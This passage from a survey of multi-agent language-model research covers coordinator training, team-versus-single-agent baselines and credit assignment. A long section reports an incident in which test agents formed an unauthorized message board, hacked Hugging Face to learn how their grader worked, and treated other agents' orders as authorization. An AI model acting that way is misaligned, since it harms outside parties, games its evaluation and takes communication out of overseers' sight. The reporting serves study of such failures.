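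Dang and colleagues also report that the teams became more compact and cyclic, with a few workers passing work back and forth. These loops may let the workers check and correct one another, but part of the change follows from using fewer workers, whether or not their work is any better. Four workers who each act once in a chain use 3 of 12 possible directed links, a density of 0.25. Two workers who take turns for four steps use both possible links, a density of 1.

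### Kimi K2.5: learning to work in parallel

The coordinator in Kimi K2.5 creates its own workers, writes their subtasks and runs several at once. The method is called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training starts with small workers to save computation before moving to larger ones. The coordinator's reward is

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}},$$

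where $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating workers, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that workers complete and $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the final result.

The first term addresses what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator does everything itself. Suppose it solves 50% of tasks alone and 40% when it first tries delegating, though good delegation would solve 70%. If it is rewarded only for solving tasks, it will stop delegating before it improves. A bonus of 0.2 for creating workers raises the average reward for early delegation from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the coordinator keeps practising.

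That bonus can encourage a different failure, spurious parallelism, in which the coordinator creates many workers without dividing the task usefully. The second term therefore rewards completed subtasks. A coordinator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks that any worker can complete. The Kimi Team gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so assigning trivial subtasks eventually earns no bonus.

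Training also limits the number of critical steps, a measure of how long the job takes when workers run side by side:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

For each stage $t$, the count of critical steps adds the coordinator's own steps to those of the slowest worker. If the coordinator takes one step and three workers take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in all. Splitting the longest job evenly between two workers would cut the count to 16. Because the measure rewards speed and doesn't penalize total computation, fifty extra workers taking 10 steps each would add 500 steps to the total without raising the count.

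The Kimi Team says that it did not presume parallel work to be better and that the coordinator learned when to use it. The prompts did not mention parallel work, but the designers chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The early bonus and the step count also favoured parallel work. The training set-up therefore largely determined that the coordinator would divide tasks, though it still had to learn how.

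The company's own results compare the resulting team, which it calls a swarm, with a single K2.5 agent.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's lead on BrowseComp shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 if the single agent can discard its history when its context window fills up. This raises the single agent's score to 74.9, so much of the swarm's advantage there may come from starting each worker with an empty context. The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. The in-house test is the weakest evidence because its tasks were designed to suit parallel work. None of these comparisons includes a swarm with an untrained coordinator, so they don't separate the effect of training from the effect of being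 able to create workers.

Kimi's website lists a scale of up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. The survey reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these figures to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, and describes all such numbers as company-reported and not independently reproduced. It describes Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained coordinator, because the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents working in parallel but do not state whether the models learned to coordinate through reinforcement learning.

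### Choosing workers by ability and price

Kimi's workers differ mainly in their instructions. When workers also differ in skill and price, the coordinator has to judge whether a more skilled worker is worth the higher price.

AOrchestra chooses a model each time it delegates a task. Its main results involve no training. With Gemini-3-Flash, it solved 80.0% of tasks on the first attempt on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, compared with 66.1% for the best rival. It led in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three tests, though in two by a single task out of what appear to be 70. In the ninth, which used DeepSeek-V3.2 to fix bugs in real software, it solved 76% of the tasks, while a simple single agent solved 84%.

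Ruan and colleagues then improved the coordinator in two ways without reinforcement learning. Training it to imitate expert examples raised its first-attempt score on GAIA by a reported 11.51%. In a separate experiment, the coordinator learned from experience in a sense, because another model rewrote its prompt after reading records of past runs, with their results and costs. This raised the score by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

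Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, used rewards to train a coordinator to make this kind of choice. The coordinator, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads a profile of each worker's abilities, price and tools. It then sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, and divides it into subtasks, noting which depend on others. Workers carry out independent subtasks at the same time, and the coordinator uses the results to choose the next milestone or to finish.

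To find out which decisions helped, E3-Orch returns to a point in a past run, keeps everything before it, makes a new decision there and runs the rest again. The alternative decisions share the same history, so earlier mistakes do not distort the comparison. When Liu and colleagues replaced these branching runs with independent ones, average scores fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points.

Each decision gets three rewards: one for success, one for costing less than the alternatives and one for producing a plan that the system can actually carry out. If $k$ of the $n$ runs that followed a decision succeeded, the reward for success is

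$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\ 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\ n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision works more often than one that failed in all $n$ runs. One success in one run gives 0.83, while two in four give 0.92, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that the decision can work. The formula separates good decisions from excellent ones less well, since four successes in four give 0.996. Even so, it did better than the plain success rate, by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

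Liu and colleagues compared E3-Orch with other systems, giving them all the same workers and, where a system had a coordinator, the same coordinator model. The table includes MAS-Zero, which designs a team for each task without training its coordinator. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks.

| Workers | Test | No team | MAS-Zero | Puppeteer | E3-Orch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 72.1 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 90.4 |
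| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 14.8 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GAIA | 3.5 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | MATH500 | 89.7 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld | 84.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GAIA | 26.5 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 45.7 |

MAS-Zero already achieves a large part of E3-Orch's gain over a single model answering directly. Training adds more, but MAS-Zero also organizes its work differently, so the gap between the two systems doesn't measure the effect of training alone. E3-Orch also got 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per price-weighted token as the best competing system. Without the cost reward, its token costs rose by 24 to 82%, while its scores fell by less than two points.

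During training, the coordinator could choose between a weaker, cheaper worker and a stronger, more expensive one. The cheaper worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the tasks. That explanation fits GAIA poorly, because the cheaper worker's share rose there even though GAIA is by far the hardest of the three. The coordinator may instead have learned where the stronger worker improves results enough to justify its price.

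The E3-Orch coordinator was trained with Qwen2.5-7B workers. It kept its lead when GPT-5-mini replaced them after training, but every system scored higher with the better workers. Adding a third worker to the pool after training tests more directly how well the coordinator chooses between workers. E3-Orch improved with this addition, and improved again when each profile described the worker's abilities in more detail. MasRouter, an earlier system that learns to assign tasks to models, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points under these changes.

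These results show that the coordinator can use a description of an unfamiliar worker, but not that it can detect a false one. A company that sells a worker has a reason to overstate the worker's abilities. An E3-Orch coordinator given an inflated profile would need some of the skill of Shu and Tian's coordinator, which had no descriptions and had to learn each worker's abilities by offering it jobs.

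### Training the workers too, and checking their reports

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) no longer kept the workers frozen. They trained one network to play both the coordinator and the workers in a team that answers research questions, updating it in both roles. Each worker searches in isolation and returns a short report, so the worker's failed searches never reach the coordinator.

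In one published example, the coordinator had to find the number of extras in a cricket match from the 1980s, identified only by clues such as a rare kind of dismissal and three players out for no runs. The coordinator narrowed the search to five matches and assigned a worker to each with the same checklist. The workers' reports ruled out four. The coordinator then rechecked the remaining scorecard and added 20 and 14 extras to get 34.

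Two verifiers check the work. Before the coordinator sees a report, a local verifier checks whether it covers the assignment and whether the evidence supports it. If not, the worker has to search further or revise the report. A global verifier checks the claims, the citations and the conditions in the question before the team submits its final answer. Both verifiers are the same network with different instructions, and neither has a reference answer, so they may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

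Wu and colleagues report no test with either verifier removed, so we can't say how much each one adds. An outside model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged 9.9% of the trained workers' reports harmful, meaning they made a confident and seriously misleading claim. If all the reports it judged had passed the local verifier, as the design intends, then the verifier missed these harmful ones, and about one in ten reports reaching the coordinator was misleading. We don't know how many other harmful reports the verifier stopped.

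The outside model is mainly used to assign credit during training. It receives the reference answer and the worker's evidence, and labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines whether the worker shares in the team's success or failure. If the team's result is one unit better or worse than the average for that question, the workers receive the following signals, before some rescaling.

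| Report | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A good report is therefore not penalized when the attempt fails, and a misleading report gets no reward when the attempt succeeds. The coordinator's reward is always based on the team's result.

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the team on BrowseComp. Three of them were trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a model that had first learned by imitation.

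| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
| Coordinator only, workers frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
| Both roles, credit by report | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

Training only the coordinator made the team slightly less accurate than imitation had. Training both roles with shared credit did little better and produced more harmful reports. The Kimi Team froze its workers to avoid this confusion over credit. The version with separate credit performed best, but it had 60 recorded training updates, compared with about 35 for each of the other two. The same judge guided the training and counted the harmful reports, so the drop in harmful reports may partly reflect workers learning its preferences.

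Imitation produced most of the gain in accuracy, raising the team's score from 58.0% with the original model to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning added one more point, but it clearly shortened the work, cutting the critical steps by 39.5% even though the reward did not penalize steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports leave fewer errors to track down, but they did not test this directly.

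They also ran each model with and without workers. Before training, the model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with workers. Afterwards it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with workers, so it had become better at research in general and had also learned to benefit from delegation. Three larger models that had received none of this training scored 6 to 9 points higher with workers than alone in the same system. Capable models can evidently have some skill at delegating already, so an experiment that starts from such a model should measure that skill before attributing any further gain to training.

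### Delegation, or one agent with tools?

Researchers can describe a trained coordinator with frozen workers either as having learned from experience to delegate or as a single agent that has learned to use tools, some of which are language models.

The mathematics favours the second view. When the coordinator in state $s$ sends an instruction $b$ to a frozen worker $w$, the probability of the next state is

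$$P(s' \mid s, w, b) = \sum_o \pi_w(o \mid b)\,P(s' \mid s, o),$$

where $o$ is the worker's output and $\pi_w$ its policy. Nothing on the right-hand side changes as the coordinator learns. The moving target problem is gone, and what remains is an ordinary task for one learner, in which a search engine could take the worker's place without any change to the training method. The researchers' own language agrees. Ruan and colleagues speak of "sub-agent-as-tools", the Kimi Team treats workers' outputs as observations, and Liu and colleagues count the workers as part of the environment.

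Directing other language models can be called delegation because of the decisions the coordinator has to make. Unlike a calculator, which reliably gives the right answer if the sum is entered correctly, a language model may misunderstand its instructions or return a fluent report that is wrong, and a better model may cost ten times as much. The coordinator therefore has to divide the work, choose a worker, explain the job and judge the result, which are most of the steps in delegation that Tomašev and colleagues describe. A manager who hires contractors for a week faces the same decisions, and the contractors' habits are also more or less fixed during that time.

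The disagreement matters most for interpreting the results. Experiments with frozen workers are good evidence that a model can learn to divide and assign work, but they are not evidence about cooperation, because a frozen worker has no reward to pursue. It cannot learn that a sloppy report earns as much reward as a careful one, as the reasoner trained with ReMA learned about blanks, and it cannot hold out for better terms. A coordinator could do very well in these tests and still have no defence against a worker that learns such things.

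The team of agents trained by Wu and colleagues meets the stricter standard in one respect, because the workers change as the coordinator does. But a single network plays every role and trains towards a single result, so a worker can never gain at the coordinator's expense.

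## Large groups of agents that form their own roles, in 2026

In the team that Wu and colleagues trained, the designers decided which agent coordinated and which ones worked. In 2026, researchers also observed much larger groups of language models that chose their own roles. These models were already trained, and no reward changed their policies while they worked together. The results therefore show what trained models do in a group, which may differ from what a group would learn by training together.

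An early example is Project Sid (2024), in which the company Altera placed large groups of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft and reported that they took up different jobs.

### SwarmWorld: roles without assignments

Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT built SwarmWorld, a simulated world with hundreds of agents that start out identical and have no assigned roles. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a reference entry on the project, the agents see only their surroundings and choose from a fixed set of actions. They design devices from the available materials and write the programs that control them, and a simulator tests whether the devices work. An agent that comes across a device can read its program and run it again. This is a form of stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared place, which biologists first described in termites.

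The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and changed roles as the group's collection of devices matured. They usually began reusing a device after coming across it themselves, rather than after hearing about it from another agent.

These roles may reflect the agents' surroundings rather than specialization. All the agents start with the same policy, so an agent surrounded by broken devices may repair them and one on empty ground may explore. Bettini and colleagues' robots similarly took different roles while sharing one network. Swapping the positions of a builder and an explorer would show whether either had become a specialist.

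In the final test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed the devices they had built to disturbances that the agents had not encountered, so the result did not depend on how observers had labelled the agents. Groups that shared a world left a broader and more resilient set of devices than agents that had searched in isolation, but isolated search remained competitive for the single best device. Chance helps here, because if each of 50 isolated agents has a 5% chance of building something excellent, at least one will succeed 92% of the time.

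A group of agents can take on roles and still get nothing done. In an informal Minecraft test in autumn 2026, 50 agents got stuck on procedure.

### Seven different models in one conversation

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) studied agents that differed from the start. Seven language models discussed a project, usually the design of a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and a list of the others, but no role. El Kandoussi ran 208 conversations under 12 conditions, had two other models label all 13,786 messages, and kept only the labels on which both agreed.

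Five of the labels, including leading, agreeing and technical detail, make up an agent's profile. The study compares two profiles $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}},$$

which is 1 when two agents show the same mix of behaviour and 0 when they have none in common. If one agent leads in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, and another does the reverse, the similarity is $0.08/0.17$, or about 0.47.

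| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Same models, no list of the others | 0.56 |
| Same models, not told their own names | 0.68 |
| Same models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Same models, empty prompt | 0.89 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |

The mixed group was more varied than the uniform one, but the uniform group contained copies of only one model, and copies of another might have varied more. More surprisingly, when the prompt was empty, with no name or list of colleagues, seven different networks behaved as much alike as eight copies of one. Removing only the list made no difference, and the effect of removing only an agent's own name was not statistically significant.

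El Kandoussi also ran each model alone. The share of messages with at least one of the five labels fell from 64.3% to 4.2%, which he takes as evidence that the profiles come from interaction. Much of this drop was inevitable, because a lone agent has nobody to lead or agree with. The fall in technical detail, from 39% of messages to 4%, is better evidence.

The groups also included an eighth model that the hosting service had withdrawn, so it returned an error at every turn. In the 21 basic conversations, other agents responded to its absence 13 times. They only noted that it was missing eight times, took over its work twice and reassigned its work three times. At most five of the 21 groups did anything about the missing member, although El Kandoussi suggests that groups have some built-in tolerance of failure. The study did not measure the quality of the plans, so it is unclear whether more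 varied groups produced better ones.

### How the agents in the Hugging Face incident organized themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 agents found one another through a software service they all used, which they turned into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was graded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs these events. Two employees of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote the report after six days at OpenAI.

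About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents differed less in ability than in their tasks, their remaining computation and when they joined, and these differences affected how they divided the work.

The main board began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task but a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research.

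The successor became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from the successor, directly or through others. The successor sent about 20% of all assignments on its first day and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. These figures suggest a looser group than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). These agents had a coordinator within a day, whereas the reinforcement learners that formed dominance hierarchies had learned who yields to whom over many games.

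They also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, veto a step or ask others to hold off. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It found a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In a less successful case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan and went ahead when none replied.

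Some conventions took time to spread. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. No other agent wrote to the first mailbox, but one wrote to the second after about five hours, and others later copied the idea.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent an order. At least 19 agents published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

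The agents never corrected a more serious mistake, which was their belief, based on a public paper about the test, that the grader would also check how they obtained an answer. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers within hours and could have passed by submitting them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores. The agents could not easily test their belief because each one stopped running once it submitted an answer and could not tell the others what had happened.

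### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. The successor often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. In several cases, the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful information.

This was a sacrifice only if the agent had something to lose. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group gains one pass and loses 0.1. The agent will volunteer if it counts the group's results, but not if it counts only its own. But if it thinks it has no chance of passing, it loses nothing by volunteering, so doing so is poor evidence that it cares about the group.

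At least some of the volunteers were probably in this last position. Many agents believed that seeing an answer obtained through the shortcut had disqualified them, and one recruiter used this as an argument for volunteering. It is harder to explain this way why some agents that were about to submit arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped running. Doing so brought them no benefit and could have disrupted the grading of their own answers. The agent that first proposed the idea removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

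Agents also made a few trades, in which one offered to help another in return for the same help. These trades don't require concern for the group, because each side gains.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI quotes agents that left because they considered the hacking unethical, and reports that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. It does not say how many refused.

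Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the attack declined. METR does not know why they stopped. Many ordinary members stopped too, so the decline does not clearly show how much the group depended on its coordinators. The board remained, and a later group of agents found it and also began signing messages, much as agents in SwarmWorld reuse devices that others have left behind.

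METR's account of the organization relies heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated and presented their motives too favourably. METR also could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

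### Why the agents worked together

One simple explanation is that the agents shared a problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task had little reason to keep working on it alone, and a general way to fool the grader would have helped every agent in that position. These agents may also have run longer, giving them more time to find the board. Giving agents with solvable and impossible tasks the same budget would separate these two effects.

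A shared problem does not explain how agents start using one another's work when nobody has told them that others exist. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale after the incident, in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents each received a short calculation and a place to store notes. The prompt presented this storage as private, but all four agents shared it. Two of them needed each other's results. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

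With shared notes, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher built the experiment independently. No pair succeeded with private notes. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the routine instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50, in both versions.

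So agents can combine their work without pressure or instructions to act as a team. They may not have realized they had a partner, because a note labelled with the missing number could have looked like something they had saved earlier. But the agents did not accept everything they read. In the same run, an agent with an unrelated task found that another had overwritten its answer of 52 with 77, so it rejected the new value and submitted 52.

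Pressure from other agents may explain more of what happened once the board existed, though it cannot explain the first request for help, which no other agent had ordered. One agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another posted an order to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions. Researchers could test this explanation fairly easily by returning an agent to the moment before such a message and comparing what it does after an order, a suggestion with the same information, and no message.

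Another possibility is that the agents imitated people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of teams, forums and colleagues making sacrifices. The recruiters, vetoes and mailboxes fit this explanation, but it can't be tested from the transcripts. Models that communicate in human language would probably use such terms whatever led them to cooperate, and almost all the agents came from one model, so they had the same training text. Testing the explanation would require comparing models trained with and without such examples, which would be very expensive.

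OpenAI believes that agents picked up the habit of communicating in later training, where some tasks let them delegate work and communicate with one another, and that the habit spread to tasks where this was not allowed. It found that serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If the agents that were allowed to work together shared a reward, they could also have learned to put a joint result ahead of their own, but OpenAI does not state how it rewarded them.

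The increase during training has at least one other explanation. If messages on improvised boards helped agents obtain answers, rewarding each agent for its own result would also have reinforced them, without any training in teamwork. In the first known message of this kind, sent during a training run on 12 May 2026, an agent asked others for a missing file. OpenAI could test these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the team tasks, and with the unauthorized channels open or closed. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour because that was outside the agreed scope. It also could not run the research model itself, since OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

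The software and instructions around a model affect its behavior, as does its training. In an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure. The agents in the July tests had run without these protections.

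## Measuring whether delegation and checking work

Researchers who plan an experiment can measure what delegation and checking contribute, but only if they compare the group with the right alternative. METR could not measure this because it had to reconstruct events afterwards.

### Comparing a team with one agent

A team usually uses more computation than one agent that answers once. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls to a language model, and a single agent would probably also do better with 15 attempts than with one. A fair test therefore compares the team with a matched-budget baseline, a single agent given the same computation or money. A simple way to use that budget is self-consistency, in which one model answers a question many times and its most common answer is taken as final.

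Counting calls is not enough, because debaters also have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers use as many tokens as a debate:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r.$$

Here $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and $r$ is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. If five agents debate for three rounds and $r$ is 0.2, then $k = 15 + 8 = 23$, so the debate should be compared with a vote over 23 answers.

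The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In experiments that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over five answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lost part of the gain from having five answers.

*PACE* reviewed nine studies and found that a team's lead over a single answer often disappears when the team is compared with a vote over several answers. This happened in 53 of the 123 comparisons that included a vote and in which the team beat a single answer. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of teams, so the review does not show how often teams win in general.

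The team's and the single agent's budgets do not have to match exactly. If a single agent with a smaller budget does as well as the team, the team has no advantage. A better result from the team shows an advantage only if the single agent's budget was at least as large. The leads reported for *RL Tango* and Dr. MAMR have not met this standard.

### Where teams gained and lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and design. There were four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that discussed their work, agents under a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

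| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because separate agents can study the news, the company's filings and its operations at the same time. But crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

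Kim and colleagues matched the teams and the single agent on the maximum number of steps and, by their account, on reasoning tokens. The teams still took 58% to 515% more turns, so it is uncertain how equal the budgets were. Extra computation might explain some of the teams' gains, but it makes their losses more striking.

They conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent scores about 45%. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test for bug fixing and terminal commands. It fits the office tasks less well, because agents that discussed their work did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%.

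The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. In the regression behind it, the term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same test. The term that remains significant shows only that scores are higher on tasks that single agents also do well. Chance could also produce part of the pattern, because each combination for bug fixing and terminal commands used just 20 problems, and a single agent's bad luck on those problems would make the team look better.

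Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let $C$ be everything the single agent can read, $M$ the messages that a team writes from it and $Y$ the right answer. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they come from:

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M).$$

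An ideal reader of $C$ could write the same messages for itself and then answer as the team would, so it could never do worse. But real models overlook facts in long texts, and a team that divides a text into shorter pieces may find more of them. The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything, which it cannot do when different companies hold different parts of the evidence.

In one set of experiments, single agents and five kinds of team answered questions that each required several facts. They had equal budgets of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the debating team 37.0%.

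Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget above 100 tokens. They count two systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, which can hide a real difference. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in a debate with the same 500-token limit. But Gemini models working alone often stopped thinking well before the limit, while a team's separate calls produced more visible reasoning, so the debate's lead may come from extra thinking.

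*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, found that teams were more efficient than single agents given the same amount of computation. The best design was a mixture of agents, in which several agents answer a question and another combines their answers. It improved the accuracy of a model with 70 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran the same test on a model with 8 billion parameters, where the mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens. A larger model may be better at combining answers.

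The result can also depend on which resource the researchers match between the team and the single agent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built from an 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 seconds per question, while the same model working alone took 21.8. The team made more calls, but its workers processed short prompts, whereas the single agent reprocessed its whole history at every step.

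### Dividing the credit

A team can beat a fair baseline even if some of its members contribute nothing. Researchers can check for this with a removal test, in which they run the team without one agent and measure how much the result falls. Suppose agent A alone succeeds with probability 0.6, agent B alone with probability 0.5, and the pair with probability 0.7. Removing A lowers the team's success by 0.2, and removing B lowers it by 0.1. These drops add up to only 0.3, not 0.7, because each agent can do much of the other's work.

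The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the same year as the Markov game, divides up the whole result. To calculate it, one adds the agents one at a time, records how much each raises the success rate, and averages over all possible orders. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.4. B adds 0.5 or 0.1, so its credit is 0.3. The credits add up to 0.7. For a set $N$ of $n$ agents, the credit of agent $i$ is

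$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the success rate of the group $S$.

The Shapley value is useful for sharing a reward among agents. The removal test is better for deciding whether to keep paying for B, because it measures what B adds while A stays, which is only 0.1.

Ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, so testing each group 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling the orders in which agents join the group. They also have to decide what replaces a missing agent, such as a blank message or a cheaper model, and the credit each agent gets depends on that choice.

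Assigning credit to single messages is harder still. Of the 84 sources in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only one explicitly estimates how the result would have changed with a different message. (Dr. MAMR rewards causal influence, but this shows whether a message affected the next one, not whether it helped.) It is similarly hard to assign credit to a coordinator's decision to create workers, because a run with five workers does not show how four would have done.

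### Tracing failures

Suppose a worker reports the wrong year, the coordinator accepts it without checking, and the team's answer is wrong. Correcting either agent's mistake would have led to the right answer, so neither agent is solely responsible for the failure. Researchers can test the effect of one message by correcting it and rerunning the rest of the task, but they need several reruns because the other agents may also behave differently by chance.

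People can agree fairly well on what kind of failure occurred. Kim and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 kinds of failure, which had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But people can agree that a team failed to check its work without knowing which agent caused the wrong answer.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-EVAL*, compared 1,328 pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task once alone and once with workers available. In more than half of the cases where only the single agent succeeded, they attributed the other run's failure to a worker's error that spread to the final result. However, in 559 of the pairs, the model had workers available but did not use them. The researchers classed 305 of these runs as better than the single agent's and 254 as worse. Since no workers were used, these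 differences must come from the changed instructions or from chance. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of what a worker contributed.

### SwarmBench: dividing work and combining results

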